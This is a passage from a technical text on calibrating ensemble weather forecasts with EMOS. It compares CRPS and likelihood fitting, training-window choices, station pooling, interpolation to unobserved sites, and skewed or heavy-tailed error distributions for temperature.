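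$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\mu}=1-2\Phi(z),\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma}=2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

The slope of the CRPS with respect to $\sigma$ changes sign at $|z|=0.83$. An observation less than 0.83 standard deviations from the forecast mean pushes the fitted $\sigma$ down, and one further away pushes it up. If the errors are normal and $\sigma$ is right, the two effects cancel on average.

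The variance coefficients $c$ and $d$ must not become negative during the search. Gneiting and colleagues found that $c$ never did. For $d$, they wrote $d=\delta^2$ and searched over $\delta$, which can take any value. The slope with respect to $\delta$ is $2\delta$ times the slope with respect to $d$, so it is zero at $\delta=0$ whatever the data. A search that starts there leaves $d$ at zero even if the spread is informative.

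Gneiting and colleagues warn that the search may stop at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. The result can depend on the starting values, though values taken from past experience usually work well, so the R package ensembleMOS lets users supply their own. Its manual page, R Documentation's *Control parameters for Gaussian (normal) EMOS models*, also lists the Nelder–Mead method, which doesn't need slopes, and a choice between the CRPS and the logarithmic score.

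Fitting so few coefficients takes little computation. Rasp and Lerch fitted one set of four to 1.6 million forecasts from German stations in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop. Fitting separate sets for more than 500 stations took about a minute. Neural networks that correct temperature forecasts often use the same closed formula as their training target, but with thousands of coefficients instead of four. Baran and Mihalina (2026) note in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* that the average score then has many local minima.

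### Maximum likelihood

Statisticians more often fit such models by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the training observations most probable. For EMOS this means minimising

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ln\!\big(2\pi(c+dS_i^2)\big)+Z_i^2\Big],$$

which is the sum of the logarithmic scores over the training data. Strictly, this is the likelihood only if the errors are independent, and errors at neighbouring stations on the same day are not. So the two methods differ only in the score they minimise, and Gneiting and colleagues suggest this as a general recipe: choose the score that matters for the task and fit the coefficients to it.

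If the errors are normal, maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation both converge to the true coefficients as the data grow. For a constant mean and standard deviation, standard large-sample theory shows that minimum CRPS estimation needs about 5% more data than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean as precisely, and about 24% more for the standard deviation. The difference can be larger for other distributions. *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) reports that CRPS estimates were about half as efficient as maximum likelihood in one model of extreme values.

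On real forecasts, Gneiting and colleagues got better results with the CRPS. They fitted EMOS both ways to the Pacific Northwest ensemble and checked the intervals that should contain two thirds of the observations:

| Variable and fitting method | Coverage (target 66.7%) | Average width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 °C | 1.615 | 2.490 |
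| Temperature, CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 °C | 1.606 | 2.487 |
| Pressure, likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 mb | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Pressure, CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.393 | 2.326 |

Likelihood fitting produced temperature intervals that were 9% wider than those from CRPS fitting and contained the observation too often. The average CRPS differed by only 0.6%. The score is nearly flat around its minimum, so it can barely change even when the widths differ enough for a user to notice. If the errors are normal, a forecast whose standard deviation is 10% too large has an expected CRPS only 0.24% above the best possible. Baran and Mihalina made use of this by adding a penalty for wide intervals to the training target of several neural networks. The intervals became 8 to 12.5% narrower, with no worse CRPS and slightly lower coverage.

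### Why likelihood gives wider forecasts

Outliers affect the fitted spread more under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS. For a forecast with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the logarithmic score improves at a rate of $z^2-1$ as $\sigma$ increases, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations between the observation and the forecast mean. This rate is 3 at $z=2$ and 35 at $z=6$. The corresponding rates for the CRPS are 0.46 and 0.56, and they never exceed $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. A few very bad forecasts can therefore widen every forecast from a likelihood fit, while a CRPS fit treats them much like ordinary misses.

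How much this matters depends on the tails of the errors. Suppose the errors follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one but has heavier tails, and suppose somebody fits a normal distribution to a very large sample of them. The likelihood fit reproduces the full standard deviation of the errors, and the CRPS fit comes out 6% narrower:

| Nominal interval | Coverage, likelihood fit | Coverage, CRPS fit |
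|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 98% | 97.1% | 96.2% |

The first row resembles the 2005 temperature result. The other rows show that the CRPS fit gains accuracy in the middle but misses more often at the edges. The 2005 comparison reported only two-thirds intervals, which favoured the CRPS fit, whereas a check of the 98% interval might not have.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that, if the mean is right and the standard deviation is off by a given factor, the CRPS always penalises a forecast that is too wide more than one that is too narrow. For a normal distribution, the logarithmic score does the opposite. Doubling the right standard deviation raises the expected CRPS by 16% and the expected logarithmic score by 0.32, while halving it raises them by 8% and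 0.81. Both scores are proper, so the true distribution still has the best expected score. When no available forecast is quite right, though, the two scores may disagree on whether a forecast that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow.

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in the summer temperature maxima of 30 climate models. Wherever a model's distribution was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, which improved the average logarithmic score for all 30 models. Making the distribution too narrow wherever it was too wide improved the average CRPS, also for all 30.

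### What a disagreement between the fits means

Gebetsberger and colleagues (2018) used the difference between the two methods to check the assumed distribution. If the distribution is right, both fits should give nearly the same coefficients, so a clear gap between them is a sign that it is wrong. They tested this with temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50 perturbed members for 11 stations in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland, from 2011 to 2016 and up to 96 hours ahead. They fitted a separate regression for each station and lead time, 311 in all, and evaluated every forecast on data not used to fit its regression.

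At one Alpine station the ensemble was underdispersed, and it was too cold because the model's grid didn't resolve the valleys well. The two normal fits disagreed clearly at some lead times, including 24 hours. The CRPS fit gave narrower 90% intervals than the likelihood fit at every lead time. Where coverage missed its target, the likelihood intervals contained too many observations and the CRPS intervals too few. At 24 hours, the histogram of PIT values had a hump in the middle under the likelihood fit, while under the CRPS fit it was flatter in the middle but had peaks near both ends. When Gebetsberger and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with Student's $t$, which can have heavier tails, the two fits nearly coincided and both histograms were almost flat.

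They then ran a simulation with known coefficients. They drew 5,000 observations from logistic distributions tied to an artificial ensemble, fitted the normal and logistic models by both methods, and repeated this 1,000 times. Under the normal distribution, the two methods gave matching means, but the likelihood fit gave a larger spread. The W shape remained with ten times as much data, so a longer record does not fix the problem. Under the correct logistic distribution, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the likelihood estimates varied slightly less between repetitions. When they instead fitted logistic distributions to normal data, the histograms were M-shaped, which indicates tails that are too heavy.

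Gebetsberger and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. Each did best on the score that it minimised, and CRPS fitting gave sharper forecasts but worse calibration in the tails. This casts doubt on the explanation by Gneiting and colleagues, who attributed the wide temperature intervals to the likelihood method and its sensitivity to outliers. The gap between 72.7% and 68.6% could equally mean that a normal distribution did not suit those errors. Gneiting and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for the whole region each day, and the combined errors from stations that are easy and difficult to forecast have heavy tails even if the errors at each station are normal.

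With few training data, the two fits also differ by chance, so only a gap that persists over many fits is informative. If the two fits agree, that supports the shape of the distribution but doesn't show that the model has the right predictors.

For a normal distribution, both methods are quick and easy, so it is practical to run both. Other distributions can limit the choice. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, provide closed CRPS formulas for many distributions, including the logistic and Student's $t$. But minimising the CRPS of the mixed distribution in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) takes so much computing that the paper also tries likelihood fitting. *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) reports that likelihood fitting was numerically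 more stable for one of its two distributions.

### The 2005 experiment

Gneiting and colleagues tested EMOS on 48-hour forecasts of temperature and sea-level pressure from the University of Washington's Pacific Northwest ensemble, which ran on 102 days between January and June 2000. They interpolated the forecasts to each station from the four surrounding grid points. For each test day, they fitted new coefficients to the 40 most recent days with both forecasts and observations. They had also tried training windows of 19 to 62 days, and they excluded the ensemble's first 63 days from the test so that all the windows could be compared on the same dates. This left 39 test days, between 24 April and 30 June.

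They compared EMOS with the raw ensemble and with a bias-corrected ensemble, in which a separate regression on the same 40 days had adjusted each member. They scored both ensembles by fitting normal curves to them. This did not worsen the ensembles' CRPS, since scoring the five values directly gave slightly worse results.

| Forecast | Coverage (target 66.7%) | Average width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
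|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 °C | 2.07 | 21.45 |
| Temperature, bias-corrected | 31.1% | 2.44 °C | 1.89 | 15.50 |
| Temperature, EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 °C | 1.61 | 2.49 |
| Pressure, raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 mb | 1.61 | 4.84 |
| Pressure, bias-corrected | 40.7% | 2.77 mb | 1.66 | 6.01 |
| Pressure, EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.39 | 2.33 |

For temperature, EMOS lowered the CRPS by 22% against the raw ensemble and by 15% against the bias-corrected one. Most of the gain over the bias-corrected ensemble came from adjusting the spread, since the EMOS mean had an average error of 2.23 °C, hardly better than the 2.28 °C of the bias-corrected ensemble mean. Calibrated temperature intervals were wide. The average EMOS standard deviation was 2.8 °C, so a 90% interval for a forecast two days ahead spanned about 9 °C.

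Bias correction made the pressure forecasts worse, although it reduced the typical error of every member. The errors of the ensemble means suggest why. For temperature, correcting the members cut the average error of their mean from 2.49 to 2.28 °C, so they must have shared much of their bias. The correction moved them in the same direction, towards the observations, and barely changed the distances between them. For pressure, the error of the mean fell only from 2.11 to 2.08 millibars, so the members' biases must have largely cancelled in the average, with some too high and others too low.

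Those opposing biases had kept the members apart. Suppose two members agree about the weather, but one always forecasts 1 millibar too much and the other 1 millibar too little. Their forecasts differ by 2 millibars before correction and are the same after it. A regression slope below one also pulls every member towards the average observed pressure, and so towards the others. Correction doesn't reduce the errors that all five members share as runs of the same regional model. The pressure range shrank by 30% while the error of the ensemble mean hardly changed, so more observations fell outside it. EMOS avoids this because it estimates the variance from the errors that remain after correcting the mean.

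Weighting the members also improved the pressure forecasts. The EMOS mean had a root-mean-square error of 2.48 millibars, against 2.69 for the bias-corrected ensemble mean. Some members contributed almost nothing. When Gneiting and colleagues left out the two that EMOS+ had dropped for pressure and refitted the model, the CRPS was 1.388, against 1.393 with all five members. Leaving out the NGM member made no difference for temperature. The University of Washington removed that member from its ensemble in August 2000, shortly after the test period.

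The improvement over the raw ensemble is too large to be due to chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. The test includes thousands of observations, but they all come from one region in one spring. Stations in the same region share their weather, especially for pressure, so the number of independent cases is much closer to 39. Gneiting and colleagues mention this when explaining why the pressure histograms were not quite flat. They also chose the 40-day window using pressure scores from the same test days, though windows of similar length did about as well.

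A more important gap is that the experiment didn't compare EMOS with a regression with constant variance. For pressure, the fitted $d$ was close to zero on most days, so EMOS was nearly such a regression itself. The experiment shows that correcting the mean and widening the distribution helped a great deal, but not how much of the gain came from letting the width vary with the ensemble's spread.

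## Which past forecasts to train on

Any training window, including the 40 days that Gneiting and colleagues used, is a compromise. Recent forecasts come from the same season as the forecast being corrected, and usually from the same version of the weather model, so their errors resemble the ones it will have. A longer window makes the estimates more stable because it contains more cases, but more of those cases come from other seasons and older versions of the model.

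Suppose a correction removes only the average bias, and the bias swings smoothly from 2 °C too warm in January to 2 °C too cold in July. In spring and autumn, the bias changes by about 0.034 °C a day. The cases in a 40-day window are about three weeks old on average, so the correction then lags the true bias by about 0.7 °C. A 10-day window lags by only 0.2 °C. But if single days have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the average of ten independent errors is typically off by 0.6 °C, compared with 0.3 °C for forty. A year-long window has almost no random error, but it corrects nothing because the bias averages zero over the year.

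Gneiting and colleagues tried every training window from 19 to 62 days on their pressure forecasts. The errors, the CRPS and the logarithmic score all fell sharply up to about 30 days, stayed flat to about 45 and then rose slowly, presumably because the bias changed with the season. Windows shorter than 30 days also gave distributions that were too narrow.

Fitting too many coefficients to too few cases typically makes the forecast distributions too narrow. If a least-squares regression estimates $p$ coefficients from $n$ independent cases, the variance of its errors is about $1-p/n$ times the true error variance on the training data and about $1+p/n$ times on new data. EMOS with five members uses six coefficients for the mean, so a standard deviation learned from the training errors is 27% too small for $n=20$ and 14% for $n=40$. Pooling many stations helped in 2005, but stations with similar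 weather add less information than the same number of independent stations.

The 40 training days spanned more than 40 calendar days because the ensemble did not run every day. For the forecast of 30 June 2000, the training set reached back to 15 April. An ensemble that runs daily collects 40 cases in about six weeks, so the best length found in 2005 doesn't directly apply to it.

### Unstable fits

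Short windows make the coefficients jump from one day to the next. *Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) shows this for temperature forecasts 36 hours ahead at Innsbruck and Hamburg. With a 40-day window, the coefficients had strong outliers at Innsbruck. At Hamburg they fluctuated with no clear seasonal pattern, even though the ensemble mean there needed little correction. The coefficients for the spread were less stable than those for the mean.

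A few unusual days can cause such jumps, once when they enter the window and again when they leave it. The spread formula can amplify the effect. Lang and colleagues made $\log\sigma$ a linear function of the ensemble's standard deviation $s$, so $\sigma$ grows exponentially with $s$. Suppose the fitted $\sigma$ is 1.5 °C at $s=1$ °C. With a slope of 0.5, a day with $s=3$ °C gets a $\sigma$ of 4.1 °C. If one bad miss on an uncertain day pushes the slope to 1.5, the same day gets 30 °C. The fit may look fine on the training days, where $s$ rarely exceeds 1 °C, and still produce an absurdly wide forecast on the first unsettled day.

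Long lead times make the problem worse. Ten-day forecasts can only be calibrated using forecasts at least ten days old, because later ones have no observation yet. The slope $b$ is also harder to estimate. Its standard error is roughly the standard deviation of the errors divided by $\sqrt n$ times the standard deviation of the ensemble mean. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C one day ahead and 4 °C ten days ahead, while the ensemble mean has a standard deviation of 4 °C and 2 °C respectively. Thirty cases then give a standard error of 0.07 for the one-day slope and 0.37 for the ten-day slope, so a true ten-day slope of 0.6 could easily be estimated as 0.2 or 1.0. Reducing the ten-day standard error to 0.07 would take more than 800 cases.

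One remedy is to limit how much the coefficients can change from one day to the next. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, fitted six coefficients for rain in Germany to the previous 30 days of data from all gauges together. Some fluctuated implausibly, especially the coefficient for the share of members without rain, which had little effect on the score. He then started each day's search from the previous day's coefficients and stopped after one step, because the first steps make the important adjustments and later ones often fit random features of the training data. The coefficients then varied much more smoothly, and the forecasts scored better than with the full search.

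The method depends on good starting values, and it can adapt too slowly when the errors really change. At Innsbruck, Lang and colleagues found that some coefficients took a long time to adjust between seasons.

Penalties can also constrain the fitted coefficients. Scheuerer's program returned twice the last valid score whenever a trial coefficient left its permitted range, to steer the search back, though in his runs the search never left the range. This kind of penalty excludes only impossible values. Discouraging implausible ones requires a penalty that grows with the size or roughness of the coefficients. Gneiting and colleagues compare their EMOS+ variant, which removes members with negative weights, to the lasso, a regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights and so sets some of them to exactly zero.

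### Using earlier years

More data is a more direct cure, and there are several ways to use old forecasts without mixing up the seasons.

The simplest way to extend the rolling training window is to add the same season from earlier years. In the version Lang and colleagues tested, a forecast for 1 March uses the latest 40 days plus the period from 20 January to 10 April in each of the four previous years. This raises the number of training cases from 40 to 364. The model is still refitted every day.

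Another way is to fit a single model to all the data and let its coefficients vary with the day of the year, $t$:

$$\mu=\beta_0+f_0(t)+\big(\beta_1+f_1(t)\big)\bar x,\qquad \log\sigma=\gamma_0+g_0(t)+\big(\gamma_1+g_1(t)\big)s.$$

The functions $f_0$, $f_1$, $g_0$ and $g_1$ are smooth curves that join up from the end of December to the start of January, and a roughness penalty keeps them from following every small fluctuation in the data. Four years of data give about 1,460 cases per station, and a single fit covers the whole year.

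A third option is to remove the seasonal cycle from the data before fitting, as Jewson and colleagues did at Heathrow. Each observation and predictor becomes a standardised anomaly, its departure from its own seasonal mean divided by its seasonal standard deviation. If the model's average January is 2 °C warmer than the observed one, this removes the bias. The remaining assumption is that forecast and observed anomalies are related in the same way all year. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) uses this approach and describes a general shift from rolling windows to fixed records of several years.

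Lang and colleagues compared a plain 40-day window, the same window with Scheuerer's one-step search, the window with earlier years added, and the smooth seasonal model. They used ECMWF temperature forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead for 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in the plains, the Alpine foreland and the mountains. The two schemes that used several years of data performed about equally well, with a median CRPS about 3 to 5% better than the plain window's. The one-step search did slightly better than the plain window in the plains and foreland but worse in the mountains.

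They fitted by maximum likelihood, which is more sensitive to outliers than CRPS fitting, so the plain window may have looked somewhat worse than it would have with the 2005 method. The result still matters when EMOS is used as a baseline. Kocsis and Baran note that machine-learning post-processors usually train on long fixed records, while rolling windows are still common for EMOS. Part of the newer method's advantage in such a comparison may come from the extra data.

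Lang and colleagues still consider the plain window good enough when less than a year of data exists.

### When the weather model changes

The weakness of long records is that weather services keep upgrading their models, and an upgrade changes the errors that EMOS has learned to correct. Suppose a valley station lies at 600 m, but the model's coarse grid puts the ground there at 1,400 m. Temperature falls by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so the forecasts are about 5 °C too cold. If an upgrade to a finer grid puts the ground at 1,100 m, the bias shrinks to about 3 °C, and the old correction makes the forecasts about 2 °C too warm. Forty days after the upgrade, a 40-day window contains only forecasts from the new model, but 324 of the 364 cases in the scheme with four earlier years still come from the old one.

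*Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) trains on only the past 45 days of forecasts, separately for each site and lead time.

Lang and colleagues tested the effect of a model change using ECMWF's upgrade of 8 March 2016, which refined the ensemble's horizontal grid. They chose it because it changed the height of the model's terrain, which was likely to affect temperature. In the plains and foreland, the schemes with several years of data kept most of their advantage even when nearly all their training data came from the old version. At the mountain stations, they lost their advantage over the two years after the upgrade but did not clearly fall behind. In the third year, with both versions in the training data, they were ahead again. The smooth model, fitted once and never updated, had the most variable results.

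This was a hard test for temperature, and training on long records still worked well. However, the test covers only one upgrade and five mountain stations, and another change could make the forecasts worse than this one did.

Richardson, Hemri and colleagues (2015), in *Calibration of ECMWF forecasts*, studied ten years of model upgrades. They corrected the forecasts for each station separately, training on rolling windows of one to five years, nearly all of which included model changes. For temperature five days ahead, EMOS reduced the CRPS by about the same percentage in 2014 as in 2004, although the raw forecasts had improved. For rain and cloud cover, the correction made more forecasts worse in some periods. They suspected that changes in the model physics were the cause but had not confirmed this.

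Reforecasts provide a long training record from the current version of a weather model. The weather service runs this version from the atmospheric conditions of past dates and pairs the resulting forecasts with the observations, so all the training cases have the current model's errors. At the time of the study, ECMWF did this once a week for the same date in each of the last 20 years. Five neighbouring weekly dates therefore give 100 cases from the same time of year.

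The drawback is the computing time, which ECMWF limited by running only five members per date. A variance computed from five members is very noisy. If the members come from a normal distribution, its standard error is 71% of the true variance, compared with 20% for fifty members. Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero, so the fitted $d$, the weight on the ensemble variance, is too small for the full ensemble.

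Richardson and colleagues compared the two sources of training data for temperature in winter 2013/14. They found no significant difference at any lead time from one to ten days, even though the reforecasts had only five members, and no significant gain from combining the two. ECMWF was about to switch to eleven-member reforecasts twice a week. One winter of temperature forecasts can't show whether the same holds for rain, where a long record of rare events should be more useful.

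### One station, all stations or similar stations

The other way to get more cases is to pool stations. Local fitting estimates separate coefficients for each station, and global fitting, which many papers call regional, estimates one set for all of them. With a 30-day window, a local fit has 30 cases and a global fit to a thousand stations has 30,000, although many of those cases come from the same weather.

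Global fitting is stable but cannot correct errors that vary from place to place. On the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, the model's smoothed terrain makes its wind forecasts persistently too low, while in Mannheim they are generally quite accurate, so no single pair of $a$ and $b$ suits both. Local fitting therefore usually scores better when it has enough data. In a German test in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts* (Lakatos, 2026), the CRPS of local fitting was about 13% lower than that of global fitting for temperature and 28% lower for wind.

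A station's own record is sometimes too short for a local fit. Lerch and Baran (2015), in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models*, had only 161 days of wind forecasts from a 52-member European ensemble for 1,738 stations. The members fell into 12 groups that each needed a weight, so the model had 15 coefficients, far too many to fit locally. A single set of coefficients for all stations, from northern Europe to North Africa, improved only slightly on the raw ensemble.

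They proposed two compromises. One adds to each station's training data the cases from the stations most similar to it, judged by local climate, past forecast errors, ensemble forecasts or location. The other sorts the stations into groups with $k$-means clustering:

1. Describe each station by a list of numbers, such as features of its climate and its forecast errors.
2. Choose $k$ centres and assign each station to the nearest one.
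3. Move each centre to the average of its stations, and repeat the assignment until the groups stop changing.
4. Fit one set of EMOS coefficients to each group.

Clustering stations and adding data from similar stations both gave significantly better forecasts than the standard global and local methods, with no numerical problems. Clustering also takes less computing than local fitting because there are fewer models to fit, whereas adding data from similar stations takes more because each station still needs its own fit, on a larger training set.

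Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting on a Grid*, estimated some coefficients separately for each station and the rest from all stations together. Their German ensemble had 20 distinguishable members, so the model had 23 coefficients. They first estimated an intercept, a slope and a constant error variance for each station. Holding these fixed, they pooled all 286 stations to estimate the member weights and the two variance coefficients $c$ and $d$. They argue that biases depend strongly on local terrain, while the relative quality of the members depends more on the weather.

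Their experiment also shows roughly how much the ensemble adds beyond its mean. For noon forecasts with a 70-day window, the raw ensemble had a CRPS of 0.960 m/s, a simpler version of the model with equal weights and a constant variance at each station had 0.684, and the full version had 0.680. Nearly all of the improvement over the raw ensemble came from the three local coefficients.

The best window depends on how the stations are pooled. Studies chose these lengths, in days:

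| Study and type of fitting | Temperature | Wind speed | Rain and cloud cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos, global | 30 | 35 | – |
| Lakatos, clustered | 30 | 90 | – |
| Lakatos, local | 450 | 60 | – |
| Scheuerer and Möller, partly local | – | about 70 | – |
| Richardson and colleagues, local | 720 | 365 | 1,816 |

Rain probably needs the longest training record because dry days provide little information about how much it will rain. Temperature also needs a long record when the model is fitted separately for each location, but a long record spans different seasons, so Richardson and colleagues removed the seasonal cycle with sine and cosine curves before fitting.

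The two local windows for wind, 60 and 365 days, probably differ so much because the score is not very sensitive to the length. In the noon forecasts of Scheuerer and Möller, the CRPS of one version fell from 0.693 m/s with 30 days to 0.681 with 50 and 0.679 with 80. Going from 30 to 80 days thus lowered the CRPS by 2%, whereas correcting the forecasts at all lowered it by 28%. They tried no window longer than 80 days in that series, so the best length may be longer.

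### Places without observations

EMOS needs observations to learn from, but most users do not live at a weather station. Global fitting solves this easily, because the same coefficients apply everywhere. With clustering, a place without observations can use the coefficients of the group it resembles most. Because such a place has no past forecast errors, it can be matched to a group only by its forecasts. Lakatos follows this approach, grouping stations by their recent ensemble means and standard deviations.

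Local coefficients are fitted only at stations, so calibrating forecasts elsewhere requires interpolation. Scheuerer and Möller corrected the forecast at each station and interpolated the resulting $\mu$ and $\log\sigma$ by kriging. Kriging estimates a value at a new place as a weighted average of station values, with weights that depend on how quickly the similarity between places fades with distance. They interpolated $\mu$ and $\log\sigma$ rather than $a$ and $b$ because the coefficients vary erratically in the mountains and a high intercept can offset a low slope.

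Distance alone was a poor guide, since a summit and the valley below it are close together but have very different winds. Scheuerer and Möller therefore used a detailed map of average annual wind speed, both to rescale the values before interpolation and to treat places with different average winds as further apart. They tested the method ten times, each time leaving out 50 of the 286 stations and predicting the wind there from the others. Both uses of the map improved the forecasts, and rescaling accounted for most of the improvement. Forecasts that used a station's own observations were better still.

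Kriging also estimates its own error, which Scheuerer and Möller add to the forecast variance. On the day they mapped, this error was about as large as the uncertainty about the weather. If the two are equal, the standard deviation at a place without observations is 41% larger than at a station. Scheuerer and Möller do not account for the error in the interpolated $\sigma$, so these forecasts will typically have tails that are too light.

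Borrowing coefficients from the single most similar station is riskier. In Lakatos's test, local EMOS with the basic predictors was the best method at stations with observations and the worst at the stations she held back.

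## Temperature and the tails of the normal distribution

The EMOS described so far always forecasts a normal distribution. This suits temperature and pressure because their forecast errors usually have many small causes, such as a slightly wrong starting state, a little too much cloud or a wind direction a few degrees off. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent contributions is close to normal if none of them dominates.

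Ensemble model output statistics needs only the forecast errors to be normal, and temperatures themselves often are not. In *Accounting for Skew when Postprocessing MOGREPS-UK Temperature Forecast Fields*, Allen, Evans and colleagues (2021) found that UK afternoon temperatures have a longer tail towards heat in summer and towards cold in winter. A good forecast predicts most of this variation, so its errors can still be close to normal. At long lead times it predicts less, and the errors increasingly take on the skewed shape of the climate.

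Gneiting and colleagues described temperature and pressure errors as approximately normal, and the PIT histograms of their EMOS forecasts were nearly flat. Gebetsberger, Stauffer and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Skewed logistic distribution for statistical temperature post-processing in mountainous areas* (2019). They fitted normal distributions to four years of ECMWF forecasts, separately for 27 stations in central Europe and for lead times of 12 to 96 hours. At the nine stations in flat country, the 50%, 80% and 95% intervals typically contained 51.1%, 80.5% and 94.3% of the observations in years left out of the fit.

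In *Do probabilistic medium-range temperature forecasts need to allow for non-normality?*, Jewson replaced the normal distribution with a kernel density, a sum of many small curves whose overall shape can be lopsided or have two peaks. The likelihood scores did not improve meaningfully. Jewson concluded that the errors are either very close to normal or depart from it in ways that the ensemble does not predict. In the second case, there could still be departures that a model could learn from past errors alone, such as ones that are the same every winter.

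### Skewed errors in valleys

Such departures occur where one cause dominates the error. On calm winter days, cold air collects at the bottom of a valley, and a weather model misses it if its grid is too coarse to represent the valley. The observed temperature is then sometimes far below the forecast but rarely far above it. On hot summer days, the floor of a narrow valley heats up strongly, and the large errors are mostly forecasts that are too low.

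Gebetsberger, Stauffer and colleagues allowed for this with a skewed logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is

$$F(x)=\left[1+\exp\!\left(-\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{-\zeta}.$$

A shape parameter $\zeta$ below 1 lengthens the lower tail, and one above 1 lengthens the upper tail. With $\zeta=1$ the distribution is the symmetric logistic. In the model, $\zeta$ varies smoothly with the day of the year. For noon forecasts 36 hours ahead at Innsbruck, in a narrow Alpine valley, the fitted skewness was about 0.6 in summer and −0.8 in winter. In Hamburg it stayed close to zero.

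A skewness of −0.85, slightly stronger than Innsbruck's in winter, corresponds to $\zeta=0.5$. The chance of a temperature more than two standard deviations below the mean is then 3.8%, and the chance of one more than two above it is 1.2%. A normal distribution gives 2.3% for both, so it understates the risk of severe frost by more than a third.

The average scores hardly register this. The table gives typical results for the 12 Alpine stations, with the share of observations that each interval contained in brackets:

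| Distribution | CRPS | 50% interval | 80% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.32 °C | 3.07 °C (50.2%) | 5.83 °C (79.4%) | 8.91 °C (93.9%) |
| Logistic | 1.31 °C | 2.80 °C (46.6%) | 5.60 °C (78.2%) | 9.34 °C (95.0%) |
| Skewed logistic | 1.30 °C | 2.84 °C (47.4%) | 5.68 °C (78.3%) | 9.45 °C (94.5%) |

At the other stations the CRPS was the same for all three distributions. Gebetsberger and colleagues see the main benefit in narrower 50% and 80% intervals, but the coverage figures weaken that claim. The logistic 50% interval was 9% narrower than the normal one, and it contained only 46.6% of the errors, compared with 50.2%. If errors are normal, that difference in coverage makes an interval about 8% narrower, which accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The 95% intervals are better evidence for the logistic distributions, since they were wider than the normal ones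 and their coverage was closer to 95%.

Averaging over a whole year also hides skewness, because winter's long lower tail and summer's long upper tail partly cancel. Temperature forecasts in the mountains therefore need a separate PIT histogram for each season and hour.

The UK study tested a different remedy, on forecasts 12 to 36 hours ahead from the Met Office's 12-member regional ensemble in 2018. Allen and colleagues standardised the temperatures and applied the Yeo–Johnson transformation,

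$$\psi(z)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{(z+1)^{\tau}-1}{\tau}, & z\ge 0,\\[2ex] -\dfrac{(1-z)^{2-\tau}-1}{2-\tau}, & z<0.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=1$ the transformation changes nothing, while a smaller $\tau$ pulls in the upper tail and stretches the lower one. They chose the $\tau$ that made the training observations look most normal, fitted ordinary EMOS to the transformed data, and transformed the resulting quantiles back into temperatures.

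With one set of coefficients for about half a million grid points, the transformation lowered the CRPS by about 2% compared with the usual CRPS-fitted normal EMOS. The improvement was a little over 3% in summer and winter, 1% in spring and autumn, and up to 10% at individual points in the Scottish mountains. The shape of the distribution does not explain all of this gain, because a normal EMOS fitted by maximum likelihood also lowered the CRPS by 2.0%. The transformation was clearly better than that version only in summer, when it lowered the CRPS by 3.3% rather than 1.9%. The skewed logistic did no better than the symmetric one. Its skewness cannot exceed about 1.14, which may be too little for summer afternoons.

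The skewed models have an extra shape parameter, which takes more data to estimate. When Allen and colleagues fitted the models separately at each of 116 grid points, using 30 days of forecasts, the skewed models were no better than the normal one and up to 2.3% worse. They suggest estimating the shape from many locations together and the other coefficients locally. However, pooling locations can itself create skewness if the errors are symmetric at each location but differ in mean and spread between locations.

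In all these fits, the skewness depends on recent data or the time of year, never on the day's ensemble. Jewson and colleagues had already proposed using the ensemble's own skewness as a predictor in *A New Framework for the Assessment and Calibration*. Its fitted coefficient would show whether a lopsided ensemble precedes lopsided errors.

### Heavy tails

Errors can also be symmetric but large more often than a normal distribution implies. This happens when the forecast standard deviation is right on average but too small on some days and too large on others, because a mixture of narrow and wide normal distributions has heavy tails. The standard deviation can be wrong on a given day because the ensemble variance is a noisy measure of that day's uncertainty and the EMOS coefficients are estimates.

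Distributions with heavier tails than the normal usually scored better in the 311 temperature regressions of Gebetsberger and colleagues (2018). When fitted by minimizing the CRPS, the logistic distribution had a better CRPS than the normal in 59% of the regressions, and Student's $t$ did in 80%. On the logarithmic score, they did better than the normal in 84% and 93%.

Student's $t$ has a parameter, the degrees of freedom, that sets the weight of its tails. The lower it is, the heavier the tails, and above about 200 the distribution is practically normal. The median of the CRPS estimates was about 11 and that of the likelihood estimates about 9. The table shows the chance of an observation far above the forecast mean for distributions with equal standard deviations:

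| Distance above the mean | Normal | Student's $t$, 9 degrees of freedom | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
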